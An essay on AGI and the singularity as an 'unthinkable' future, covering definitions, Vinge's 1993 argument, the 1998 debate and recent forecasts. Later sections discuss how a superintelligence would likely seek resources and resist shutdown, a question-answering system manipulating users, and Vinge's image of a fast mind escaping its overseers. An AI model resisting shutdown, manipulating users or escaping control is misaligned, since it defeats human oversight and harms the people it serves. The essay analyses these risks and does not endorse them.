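# Artificial general intelligence as an unthinkable future, and what expecting it does to planning and imagination

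## What it means to call a future unthinkable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many who expect such a system soon also expect it to change the world so much that nobody can usefully say what comes afterwards, and some have begun to plan around that change. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the "singularity", a supposed turning point in AI-driven progress, had begun on 1 January and that Stripe had operated on that basis since. Primack and Lawler (2026) report in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that the company's leaders think staying private is best at such a moment, because a private company can pay for acquisitions and long-term investments without diluting its shareholders. On the same day Stripe confirmed that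 it was buying OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It did not disclose the price, which Primack and Lawler put at more than $8 billion, mostly in stock.

The Collisons admitted that "singularity" was a fuzzy word, and their evidence that one had begun was commercial. According to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026), they pointed to a jump in the rate at which people start firms, and they planned to list the bottlenecks on the way to a "quadrillion-dollar world". Stripe told Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, that incorporations through its service for founding companies had more than doubled since January and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. These figures suggest a boom, but they do not show that the future has become unknowable. The Collisons did not treat it as unknowable either, since listing bottlenecks involves forecasting.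 It is also unclear whether the expectation changed their plans. Stripe was already private, and Primack and Lawler took the letter to mean that any stock market listing remained on indefinite hold.

### The terms, and why the definition matters

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, whereas AGI need only match people. The usual link between the two is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The loop stalls if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a person can expect AGI without expecting an explosion.

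Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It doesn't have to be general. A system that only discovered new drugs and materials might qualify if it discovered enough of them.

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which progress of this kind makes existing models of the future useless. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, and others have since stretched it. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, added that people would merge with their machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. In the lecture, which he published in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quoted Vinge on "a point where our models must be discarded". He gave a milder description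 himself, saying that science and technology would move so quickly that people would find it hard to keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its "foothills". It is unclear whether these men agree, because they may mean different things by the word. People who struggle to keep up with events, as Clark described, can still have a fairly good idea of where those events are heading, which would not be possible if their models had become useless.

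AGI also lacks an agreed definition. In "Unsocial Intelligence" (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart collected the definitions in use and sorted them by the choices behind them. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris and colleagues rejected economic value as the only measure and excluded physical tasks. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed an employment test in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee.

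Suppose a nineteen-year-old deciding whether to train as an electrician reads that AGI is five years away. If the writer was using the definition in "Levels of AGI", the forecast could come true even if no machine could wire a house. Nilsson's test tracks the rising percentage of jobs machines can do rather than a single arrival date, so the student would need to know when that percentage will include electricians. A writer who follows OpenAI's charter is predicting upheaval in paid work generally, though electrical work might still be among the work that machines don't do better than people. The same date therefore has different implications for the student depending on the definition. Conversely, two people whose dates are ten years apart may expect much the same events but apply the label "AGI" to different ones.

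Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar use an even narrower test for what they call artificial *capable* intelligence. The system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. A machine might pass by running a clever online business and leave most jobs unchanged.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that anyone who decides which tasks count is also deciding which human work matters, so such choices are never purely technical. OpenAI's definition, for instance, leaves out unpaid care. That seems right, but other people can still check a forecast about AGI once the forecaster has settled on Nilsson's fraction or Suleyman's million dollars as the test.

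The choice of definition also determines how much the forecaster still has to prove. "Transformative AI will transform society" is true by definition, but "A system that matches people at intellectual tasks will transform society" could be false if, say, firms were slow to adopt the system or the law kept it out of hospitals and courts. Writers who switch between the two meanings can make great social change seem to follow automatically from a test score.

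### Four senses of "unthinkable"

A future may be merely hard to forecast, meaning that better evidence would help. A family does not know whether its old boiler will last the winter, but an engineer could inspect it and give them a better idea. Most arguments about AGI timelines, meaning estimates of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, treat the question this way. People cite test results, spending and the pace of past progress as evidence.

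A future is unforecastable when no evidence available now would help predict it. A couple who book an outdoor wedding for next June cannot find out today whether it will rain that afternoon, whatever instruments they buy. Forecasts of rain on a particular afternoon have a prediction horizon of perhaps two weeks, beyond which present knowledge no longer supports them. The couple can still plan, because weather records give them the odds of rain in June. Nothing they learn now will improve on those odds, but they can hire a tent. It is harder to say whether anything like weather records exists for AGI. Someone who says that AGI has no precedent is claiming that we have no such odds for it, as well as no forecast.

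Other futures are inconceivable because people lack the concepts to think about them. A four-year-old cannot worry about the interest rate on a mortgage, and more data on interest rates would not help her until she learned what a loan is. Nobody can give an example from their own future, because describing it would mean conceiving it, so the examples always come from children or the past. This makes it hard to check whether a future is inconceivable. Some of what would follow superintelligence may well be, but one person's failure to picture something is weak evidence that no one could.

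Finally, people can conceive of a future and still ignore it. Many adults know they will die but have not written a will. They have the evidence and concepts they need but have left the matter out of their planning, which they can remedy by seeing a solicitor.

People switch between these senses without noticing. A manager hears that experts disagree about AGI, concludes that nobody can know anything about it, and drops it from the company's ten-year plan. But the disagreement is evidence only that AGI is hard to forecast, and a little research is especially worthwhile when a future is hard to forecast. Even if AGI were unforecastable, that would not justify dropping it from the plan, just as not knowing the weather did not lead the couple with the tent to assume it would be sunny.

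Clark's lecture mixes the senses too. He took a phrase from Vinge about models that people must discard, which suggests a future that can't be forecast. Yet he went on to forecast that science as a whole would speed up and that new general-purpose technologies might appear more often. As evidence, he cited AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, the design of viruses, and the remote running of laboratory equipment. He thought the economists, bankers and policymakers in his audience were ignoring this future. They expected too little change, in his view, and should prepare for more.

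Someone who calls the future unknowable may mean only part of it. The date of AGI, its effect on wages and the aims of a superintelligence are separate questions, and a person may reasonably think that research can help answer one but not another.

Expecting AGI can also make futures without it hard to imagine. Someone sure that AGI will arrive within a few years may have trouble picturing a 2045 with ordinary careers, pensions and slow medical progress. Something similar happens to a couple who have been about to emigrate for five years and have stopped repairing their flat. They could easily conceive of staying, and may well stay, but they no longer think about it.

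Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, calls this kind of process foreclosure. Barkett argues that once a vision of the future looks inevitable, people stop raising the alternatives without bothering to refute them, and anyone who mentions one sounds out of date. Barkett is thinking mainly of futures in which AGI development goes at another pace or under other institutions, and a future with no AGI at all is a more extreme case. The evidence is limited because Barkett's material is two essays by the heads of AI companies, and, as Barkett acknowledges, a close reading of essays cannot establish what happens in readers' minds. The claim that expectation narrows imagination is therefore a plausible hypothesis, and testing it would take a study of readers.

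### How an expectation acts on the present

Stripe's founders made a statement about the future to justify something they were doing in the present. Sociologists have studied such statements for decades, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Two of its standard works are Harro van Lente's 1993 study of promises in technology and a 2006 article by Mads Borup and colleagues. Barkett summarises the 2006 article as arguing that people who promise a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy to it, which make the promise more likely to come true. An expectation that changes the present in this way is called performative. A familiar example is a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and may bring the bank down. An expectation can also defeat itself, as when a town believes a flood warning and raises its dyke, which keeps the flood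 out of the streets.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define a sociotechnical imaginary as a publicly performed, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. They developed the idea by comparing countries, beginning with nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. A private hope is not an imaginary, because people have to share the vision and perform it in public. Institutional backing gives the vision weight. Barkett's example is that a claim about humanity's future counts for far more when it comes from the head of the company building the system than from an anonymous blogger. Because the future has to be desirable, the concept fits promises of abundance from AGI much better than predictions of catastrophe, though both circulate and sometimes the same people make them.

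The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues that when people cannot calculate what will happen, they make economic decisions by relying on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they treat as if they were true. Someone who opens a restaurant, for example, does not know whether customers will come, but she imagines a full dining room and signs the lease. These expectations are fictional because they are imagined, but they may still come true.

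The harder a future is to forecast, the more decisions about it depend on how people imagine it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) extends Beckert's argument. Ordinary hype ends when the product disappoints, and people can tell fairly soon whether a narrow technology such as insulin works. AGI promises, on this account, concern a vague capability in an undefined future, so no particular disappointment can refute them and investors can stay excited for a long time. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this deep hype. The description fits some promises better than others, because a forecast that names a year and a test can be proved wrong.

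OpenAI's founding promise illustrates how a claim leads to funding and then to obligation. The promise, set out in the company's 2018 charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors could not verify that such a system was possible, but they could decide whether to act as if it were.

Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised what was then the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up, while researchers were still disputing what AGI meant and whether anyone could build it. Venture capitalists accept years of losses for a chance of enormous growth, and few products could bring more growth than a machine that can do most paid work.

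The money brought obligations. A company in this position hires researchers and buys computing power on a scale that fits the promise, and its investors have paid a price that makes sense only if the growth arrives. Its managers can no longer treat AGI as one project among several, because giving it up would tell the investors that they had overpaid. Rival firms have to explain to their own backers why they are not attempting the same thing. The charter and the funding are matters of record, but the claim that pursuing AGI stopped being optional for the company is an inference from how such investment works. The promise was also not the only reason for the funding, since by then OpenAI had products that people used.

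A sociologist can establish that talk of AGI brings in money, flatters the companies that build it and crowds out other ideas, but AGI may still be coming. Barkett asks how outsiders could contest the companies' vision, and leaves aside whether that vision is accurate. Belsunces Gonçalves is less careful and describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, a claim that needs evidence about machines. Some has since appeared. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. A machine that can do this might still fail to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so on some definitions it is not AGI. But the papers are strong evidence against the view that there is nothing behind the promise of AGI except finance and rhetoric, a view that an analysis of finance and rhetoric could not have confirmed or refuted.

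The same caution applies to forecasts of AGI that turn out to be right. If expectations help cause what they predict, some of the predicted progress happened because investors believed such forecasts. In that case, a correct forecast is weaker evidence than it seems that the outcome was bound to happen anyway.

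## Vinge's argument that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be known

The phrase about discarded models that Jack Clark quoted to the International Monetary Fund comes from a talk that Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the published version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he also wrote about brain implants, chess and immortality, but his main argument is short. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

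1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will take over the work of invention, including the invention of still more intelligent minds, and progress will become far faster.
3. They will differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals.
4. Our models of the future come from a world in which humans do the inventing.
5. So when such minds arrive we will have to discard our models, and we cannot know what will follow.

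Vinge never wrote step 4 down, but the conclusion depends on it.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come about in four ways. Computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with machines, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" sets no fixed date for checking it.

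Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computation than most people believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come.

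Vinge supports steps 2 and 3 with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection works through what happens to real animals, so many members of a species have to fall through thin ice before the species acquires a fear of it. A person can imagine falling through instead. Vinge thought this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He thought machines that ran such imagined trials even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

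The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" before Vinge did. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann saw technology approaching a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In either case, even if human affairs as we know them end, people might still be able to predict what comes after. For example, people whose valley will soon be flooded for a reservoir know both that life there cannot go on as before and how high the water will come.

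Vinge took the runaway in step 2 from I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that the first machine to far surpass human intellect would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, but nobody did. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good's passage describes how quickly machine intelligence would grow and leave human intelligence behind, and Vinge added the claim that nobody can know what happens next.

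Vinge supported this argument by distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. The weakly superhuman kind is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asked the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of his own time. Such a mind would be dangerous but quite easy to understand, and Vinge predicted its behaviour with confidence. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and clearly thought it would not.

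The unknowable future in step 5 therefore depends on strong superhumanity, yet Vinge said a good deal about that too. He expected such minds to share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds might then no longer apply. He listed human extinction as one possible outcome. He also recommended thinking about strong superhumanity as a way to reach "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", which implies that some guesses about that world are better than others.

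Vinge drew his evidence that people already felt the change coming from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation reached the unknowable within decades. This is weak evidence about the future, because a novelist needs characters that readers can follow. Damien Sullivan, a contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), pointed out that humans might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities, which no storyteller could portray, while an economist recorded only "a modest increase in GNP".

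The belief changed how Vinge worked. To go on imagining the future, he had to change the laws of nature in his fiction, so he invented a setting, the Zones, in which technology can advance only so far in some regions of space. In the "Slow Zone", progress stops after a few hundred years and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Vinge later said the Zones gave him a playing field for trying out different possibilities.

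### The debate of 1998

Conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so the economist Robin Hanson organized a more focused one. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join two weeks of argument on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. Vinge noticed that these critics mainly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas most people he met doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind.

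The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" was several ideas under one name. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he separated three of them. Verticality is the claim that progress will become so fast that its curve is close to vertical, and Superintelligence is the claim that minds greater than human ones will appear. Unpredictability is the claim that we cannot know anything about the world afterwards, which is much stronger than saying that we know little about it now. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but a person can accept that superintelligence is coming fast and still reject Unpredictability, as Bostrom was inclined to do.

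#### Whether progress would become that fast

Hanson doubted that the runaway would happen. He wrote that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades, but the pace of improvement in chips had not accelerated because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder. People tend to make the easy improvements first. He also thought that quicker thinking would bring a single jump in output rather than permanently faster growth. If new software lets an architect's office finish its drawings in half the time, the office will produce more drawings every year from then on, but it will not keep speeding up.

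Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, added that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, and would have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". These arguments allow for very rapid change, but they bear on whether the future can be known, because people can revise their models during a change that takes twenty years and would not have time to during one that takes a weekend.

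#### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge liked to say that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly about anything, not because creatures can understand only those less intelligent than themselves. He argued that a mind with general language and abstract thought can grasp at least the outline of a more capable mind, though perhaps slowly and with a lot of explanation. Groups can go further, since they already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member.

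Damien Sullivan made a similar argument from computing. A computer with little memory can do less in practice than one with a great deal, but both can in principle carry out the same computations, whereas a wristwatch cannot. Sullivan thought that people were like the computers in this respect, and that nobody had given a reason to expect another such difference in kind between us and a superintelligence. This is a better argument that we could understand a superintelligence in principle than that we would in practice. A proof that takes ten thousand years to read is comprehensible in principle, but that would not help anyone plan.

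Hal Finney disputed the claim that we will understand posthumans no better than insects understand us, because he doubted that insects do so badly. They may have no understanding in our sense, but their instincts contain a working model of the world that includes humans. Butterflies fly away from large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around us, often harming us. These insects predict the parts of human behaviour that affect them, though they could not predict an election. We might similarly predict simple things about posthumans while having no idea what they were thinking.

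This is a good reply to the claim that we could predict nothing, but it is less comforting than it seems. Insects evolved their instincts through enormous numbers of deaths. Finney's examples are also species that have survived us, and others have not. A moth's instincts don't help it when somebody sprays a field with a new insecticide. People would be meeting superintelligence for the first time, without generations of trial and error, and would have to rely on the abstract reasoning that Hanson emphasised.

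#### What could still be predicted

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, began by arguing that to predict is to treat some outcomes as likelier than others, so the future is unpredictable only if we have no grounds for doing that. The 1996 American presidential election, for example, was not certain in advance, but anyone who looked at the evidence could say that Bill Clinton would very probably beat Bob Dole. Mitchell Porter, another contributor, mocked the idea that we have no such grounds, announcing that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

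Nielsen thought physics could rule out many outcomes. Special relativity makes it very likely that no machine will ever signal faster than light. He also noted that in 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. So people can establish some limits on a superintelligence with knowledge they already have, and may find more limits. Nielsen was less sure about politics and economics, which people forecast badly even without superintelligences.

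Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of what they did. Since people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would shape everything it built. This suggested to him that the future has a limited number of "tracks", one for each set of values the superintelligence's makers might plausibly hold. Someone who knew the superintelligence's values could predict that matter would gradually take whatever form was most valuable by that standard.

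Most of this depends on knowing what the superintelligence wants. A machine that did not care about expansion might not expand, and the tracks follow from the makers' values only if the makers succeed in passing them on. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but described this as a serious mistake rather than the normal case. He saw no reason why a superintelligence should correct the mistake by itself, and gave the example of one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. He also admitted that a person might know which values had won and still not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

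One of his distinctions considerably weakens the goldfish comparison. He wrote that we may be unable to imagine what posthuman bliss would feel like and still be able to predict how posthumans will behave. Parents of a newborn, for example, know that she will wake up hungry even though they have no idea what it is like to be her.

#### Whether the claim stops people from thinking

Bostrom's most practical objection was that if we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it, and there is no reason to try to make it go well. Vinge did not want that conclusion. In 1993 he had compared the singularity to an avalanche that people might start in a better or a worse way, although he admitted that it may not be clear what "the right guiding nudge really is". Anyone who hopes to find the right nudge must believe that some effects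 of nudging are predictable.

Transpolitica's later *What is the Singularity?* defends combining unpredictability with urgency. It argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond our own without knowing what those ideas will be, so we can expect profound change and should act before it comes. This explains why somemight hurry, or try to delay that change, but not how anyone could choose a direction. People would need to know something about the superintelligent beings before they could decide whether to keep them out or prepare to welcome them.

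In practice, people still had hopes about this future. Eliezer Yudkowsky also contributed to the 1998 debate. He was a teenager then, and is now one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Asked whether the singularity would be a good thing, he answered "Yes", because he thought superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is good. Someone who thought nothing could be known about such beings would have had to answer "Mu" to both questions.

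Anders Sandberg, a researcher who wrote on transhumanist ideas, worried that the claim shut down discussion, according to a comment by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. Sandberg distinguished three ideas of the singularity. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when progress, after accelerating for a long time, begins to slow down. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it overwhelms people and leaves them feeling helpless. Many discussions ended with someone saying that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by calling something the will of God.

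Hanson agreed that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people, and said that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would come after superhuman intelligence. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. These complaints came from people who wanted to do such analysis and had met resistance, and nobody counted how many others had given up. But the people complaining belonged to the group that took Vinge's idea most seriously. David Brin, also commenting, saw the idea as one more in a long line of hopes for transcendence.

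#### Vinge's retreat

Vinge replied with a much milder claim than that of an opaque wall. He wrote that a few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, which would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also explained that he had meant "singularity" as a metaphor from physics, for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, as at a mathematical singularity.

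Vinge retreated only partly from the strong version, saying that his intuition still favoured it, though he had no decisive argument for it. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, which made decisions using extraordinarily good intuition supplied by its unconscious part. He could imagine that fairly easily, since most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious too. He told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow enough to leave time for it, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

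Vinge also suggested how to tell in advance whether the singularity was coming. If programmers kept building large systems by ordinary software engineering, he would bet that the systems would become too complex to manage and progress would stall. If instead the most powerful systems became less predictable, so that in ten or fifteen years biological terms described them best, the singularity was probably on its way. His timing was somewhat early, but neural networks, which get their abilities from training instead of line-by-line instructions, fit his description rather well. The forecast is useful, but it covers only the period before the singularity, not what follows, which he thought was impossible to predict.

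In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and argued that the dispute was now about timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson wanted an argument for it. Nine days later, after Vinge restated his two mild points and left the form of the posthuman world open, an exasperated Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

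Alexander Chislenko had proposed replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and moves as the observer does. In another message, *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), Vinge agreed that "horizon" might suit someone who became superhuman, and who might take the change in stride. He kept "singularity" because the change could be so great that it would be misleading to say that the same person had come through it. He compared it to the change from a four-celled embryo into a child. His concession makes unknowability depend on the observer. An unaided person in 1998 might be unable to understand a future that someone with better tools in 2040 could understand.

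### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), later divided views of the singularity into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, which let us date new inventions fairly precisely |
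| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what superhuman engineers will do. The Event Horizon school says such predictions are impossible, and the Intelligence Explosion school says those engineers will improve chips much faster than today's rate. A writer who treats the schools as one can therefore give an exact date for the singularity and call everything after it unknowable, without noticing that the date may rest on a method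 inconsistent with the second claim.

Yudkowsky placed Vinge in the Event Horizon school, whose strong claim is that to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is. He illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

The example also shows what is wrong with the argument. A club player playing Deep Blue can predict that he will lose even though he cannot predict its moves. Deep Blue's skill is the reason he cannot predict the moves and also the reason the result is so certain. Similarly, a passenger can expect a good taxi driver to reach the station without knowing which streets the driver will take. Even if we cannot predict a superintelligence's plans, it does not follow that we cannot predict their outcome.

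But the club player knows that Deep Blue is programmed to win. Suppose instead that a grandmaster plays her six-year-old nephew. She may want to beat him, lose convincingly, or keep the game going until dinner, and she is skilled enough to make any of these results nearly certain. A spectator who does not know which result she has chosen cannot predict who will win, even if he knows how well she plays. He can predict only that she will probably get the result she wants. Similarly, if nobody knows a superintelligence's goals, knowing its ability does little to help predict what will happen. Chess also has fixed rules that both sides know, while a superintelligence might find possibilities that its opponents did not know existed.

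The spectator can still guess that the grandmaster will probably keep control of the board for most of the game, whichever result she wants, since a player who has lost control can't choose how it ends. AI researchers call a similar argument instrumental convergence. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computing hardware, and a system that people have switched off usually cannot achieve its goal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI. They write that the final goals of systems far beyond human ability become hard to predict, but that we can analyse the sub-goals such systems would share, including acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.

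This prediction is substantial and alarming, because a machine that competed with people for energy and could not be switched off would matter to them whatever its final goal was. The prediction applies only to systems that pursue long-term goals, and Genewein and colleagues discuss designs that might partly avoid the problem, such as systems that seek only immediate rewards. They warn that even a machine built only to answer questions could have an incentive to manipulate its users into asking easier ones.

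Unlike the spectator, who has to guess the grandmaster's intentions, the people who build AI are trying to set the machine's. If they could do this reliably, Bostrom's method would work and the broad outcome would be much easier to predict. Genewein and colleagues describe theoretical ways to make a system accept correction, but say that turning these into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge. The aims of a future superintelligence are therefore hard to predict mainly because engineers cannot yet set them reliably, and Vinge's argument does not show that this must remain true.

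### What can be stated about superintelligence now

Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would have to do this across nearly all fields of human activity, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Even this system would face limits that people can already describe. It could not send information faster than light, and its computation would use energy. It would have to wait for the results of experiments it could not simulate accurately enough, including many on living organisms. Its measurements would be imprecise, and no method would exist for solving some mathematical problems. Its intelligence would also have a theoretical upper limit. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, devised an idealized mathematical agent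 called AIXI, which no other agent can outperform on average across all the tasks a computer could pose, if simpler tasks count for more. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can use it to study the upper end of intelligence without being superintelligent themselves.

Nielsen would have welcomed this list of limits, but Genewein and colleagues admit that we cannot easily tell from it whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. In chess, for example, there are too many possible games for a computer ever to play provably perfectly, but computers still beat people because a good approximation is enough. For many practical problems, nobody knows how good an approximation is possible, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that sometimes the only way to learn this is to find one and run it.

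They ask whether the abilities of superintelligence are fundamentally unpredictable, and answer "Not quite." Researchers can measure how performance rises with computing power and extend the curve. This has worked remarkably well for larger models of the same family but has failed in other settings. They can also forecast some things without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive. If the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work keeps falling at their conservative estimate of fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They are much less confident about systems that improve themselves, because there is no historical record on which to base a model. Such improvement might explode or might taper off fairly quickly, and the range of forecasts can become so wide that its middle is of little use for making decisions.

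They also suggest that a series of large changes might be a more accurate picture than a single great step. If so, Chislenko's horizon describes the situation better than Vinge's wall, because people who had lived through one change would know more about the next and would have a chance to correct their models before it came.

The strong form of Vinge's claim, that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be forecast, is reasonable for only some parts of that future. We can already predict some of it from physics, cost trends and the analysis of shared sub-goals. But nobody can now predict in detail what a mind much better than ours at inventing would invent, because doing so would amount to making the invention. Present evidence also can't show how well a problem can be solved if the only way to find out is to solve it. Most other questions, such as how fast progress will be and what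 goals the systems will have, are ordinary hard forecasting problems, and better evidence would improve the answers.

Some of that future may also be inconceivable to us, and the 1998 critics could not rule this out. Hanson expected that people could learn any new concepts they needed. This is a guess, but a better one than the goldfish comparison. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that would support him, that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, such machines might think much faster than people but still in terms people could learn. If it is wrong, there may be ideas ahead that nobody can yet describe, but planners will still be able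 to work on questions that do not depend on them. A hospital manager can use the cost trend to estimate what today's AI work will cost in 2032, even though she cannot tell whether a superintelligence will have cured ageing by then.

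## Historians on a future with no precedent

Anyone who uses a cost trend to estimate the price of AI work in 2032 assumes that the future will continue the past in at least one respect. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history at Bielefeld University, thinks the most radical visions of technology lack this assumption. In his view, people now imagine a future that does not grow out of anything before it, and historians who try to fit it into a longer story make it look more familiar than it is. He builds on an older theory about how people connect the past with the future.

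### Experience and expectation

In *Futures Past*, first published in 1979, the German historian Reinhart Koselleck describes the connection between past and future using two concepts, the space of experience and the horizon of expectation. The space of experience is the past as people carry it with them, in what they remember, what they have absorbed without noticing, and what earlier generations have handed down. The horizon of expectation is the future as people hold it in mind now, in their hopes, fears, plans and calculations. It extends further than a forecaster's prediction horizon, because people also expect things they cannot forecast.

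People form expectations from experience, though never from experience alone. More than a century after the English executed Charles I, the French minister Turgot urged Louis XVI to avoid the same fate by making reforms. Turgot had the right precedent, but his warnings were in vain.

For most of European history, people's expectations stayed close to their experience. Two hundred years ago, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe. They depended on the harvest, learned their skills from their parents and expected their children to do the same. Christians also expected the end of the world, which would be entirely different from anything they had experienced, but that expectation concerned what lay beyond earthly life and had little effect on what they expected within it. Machiavelli could therefore advise anyone who wanted to predict the future to look to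 the past.

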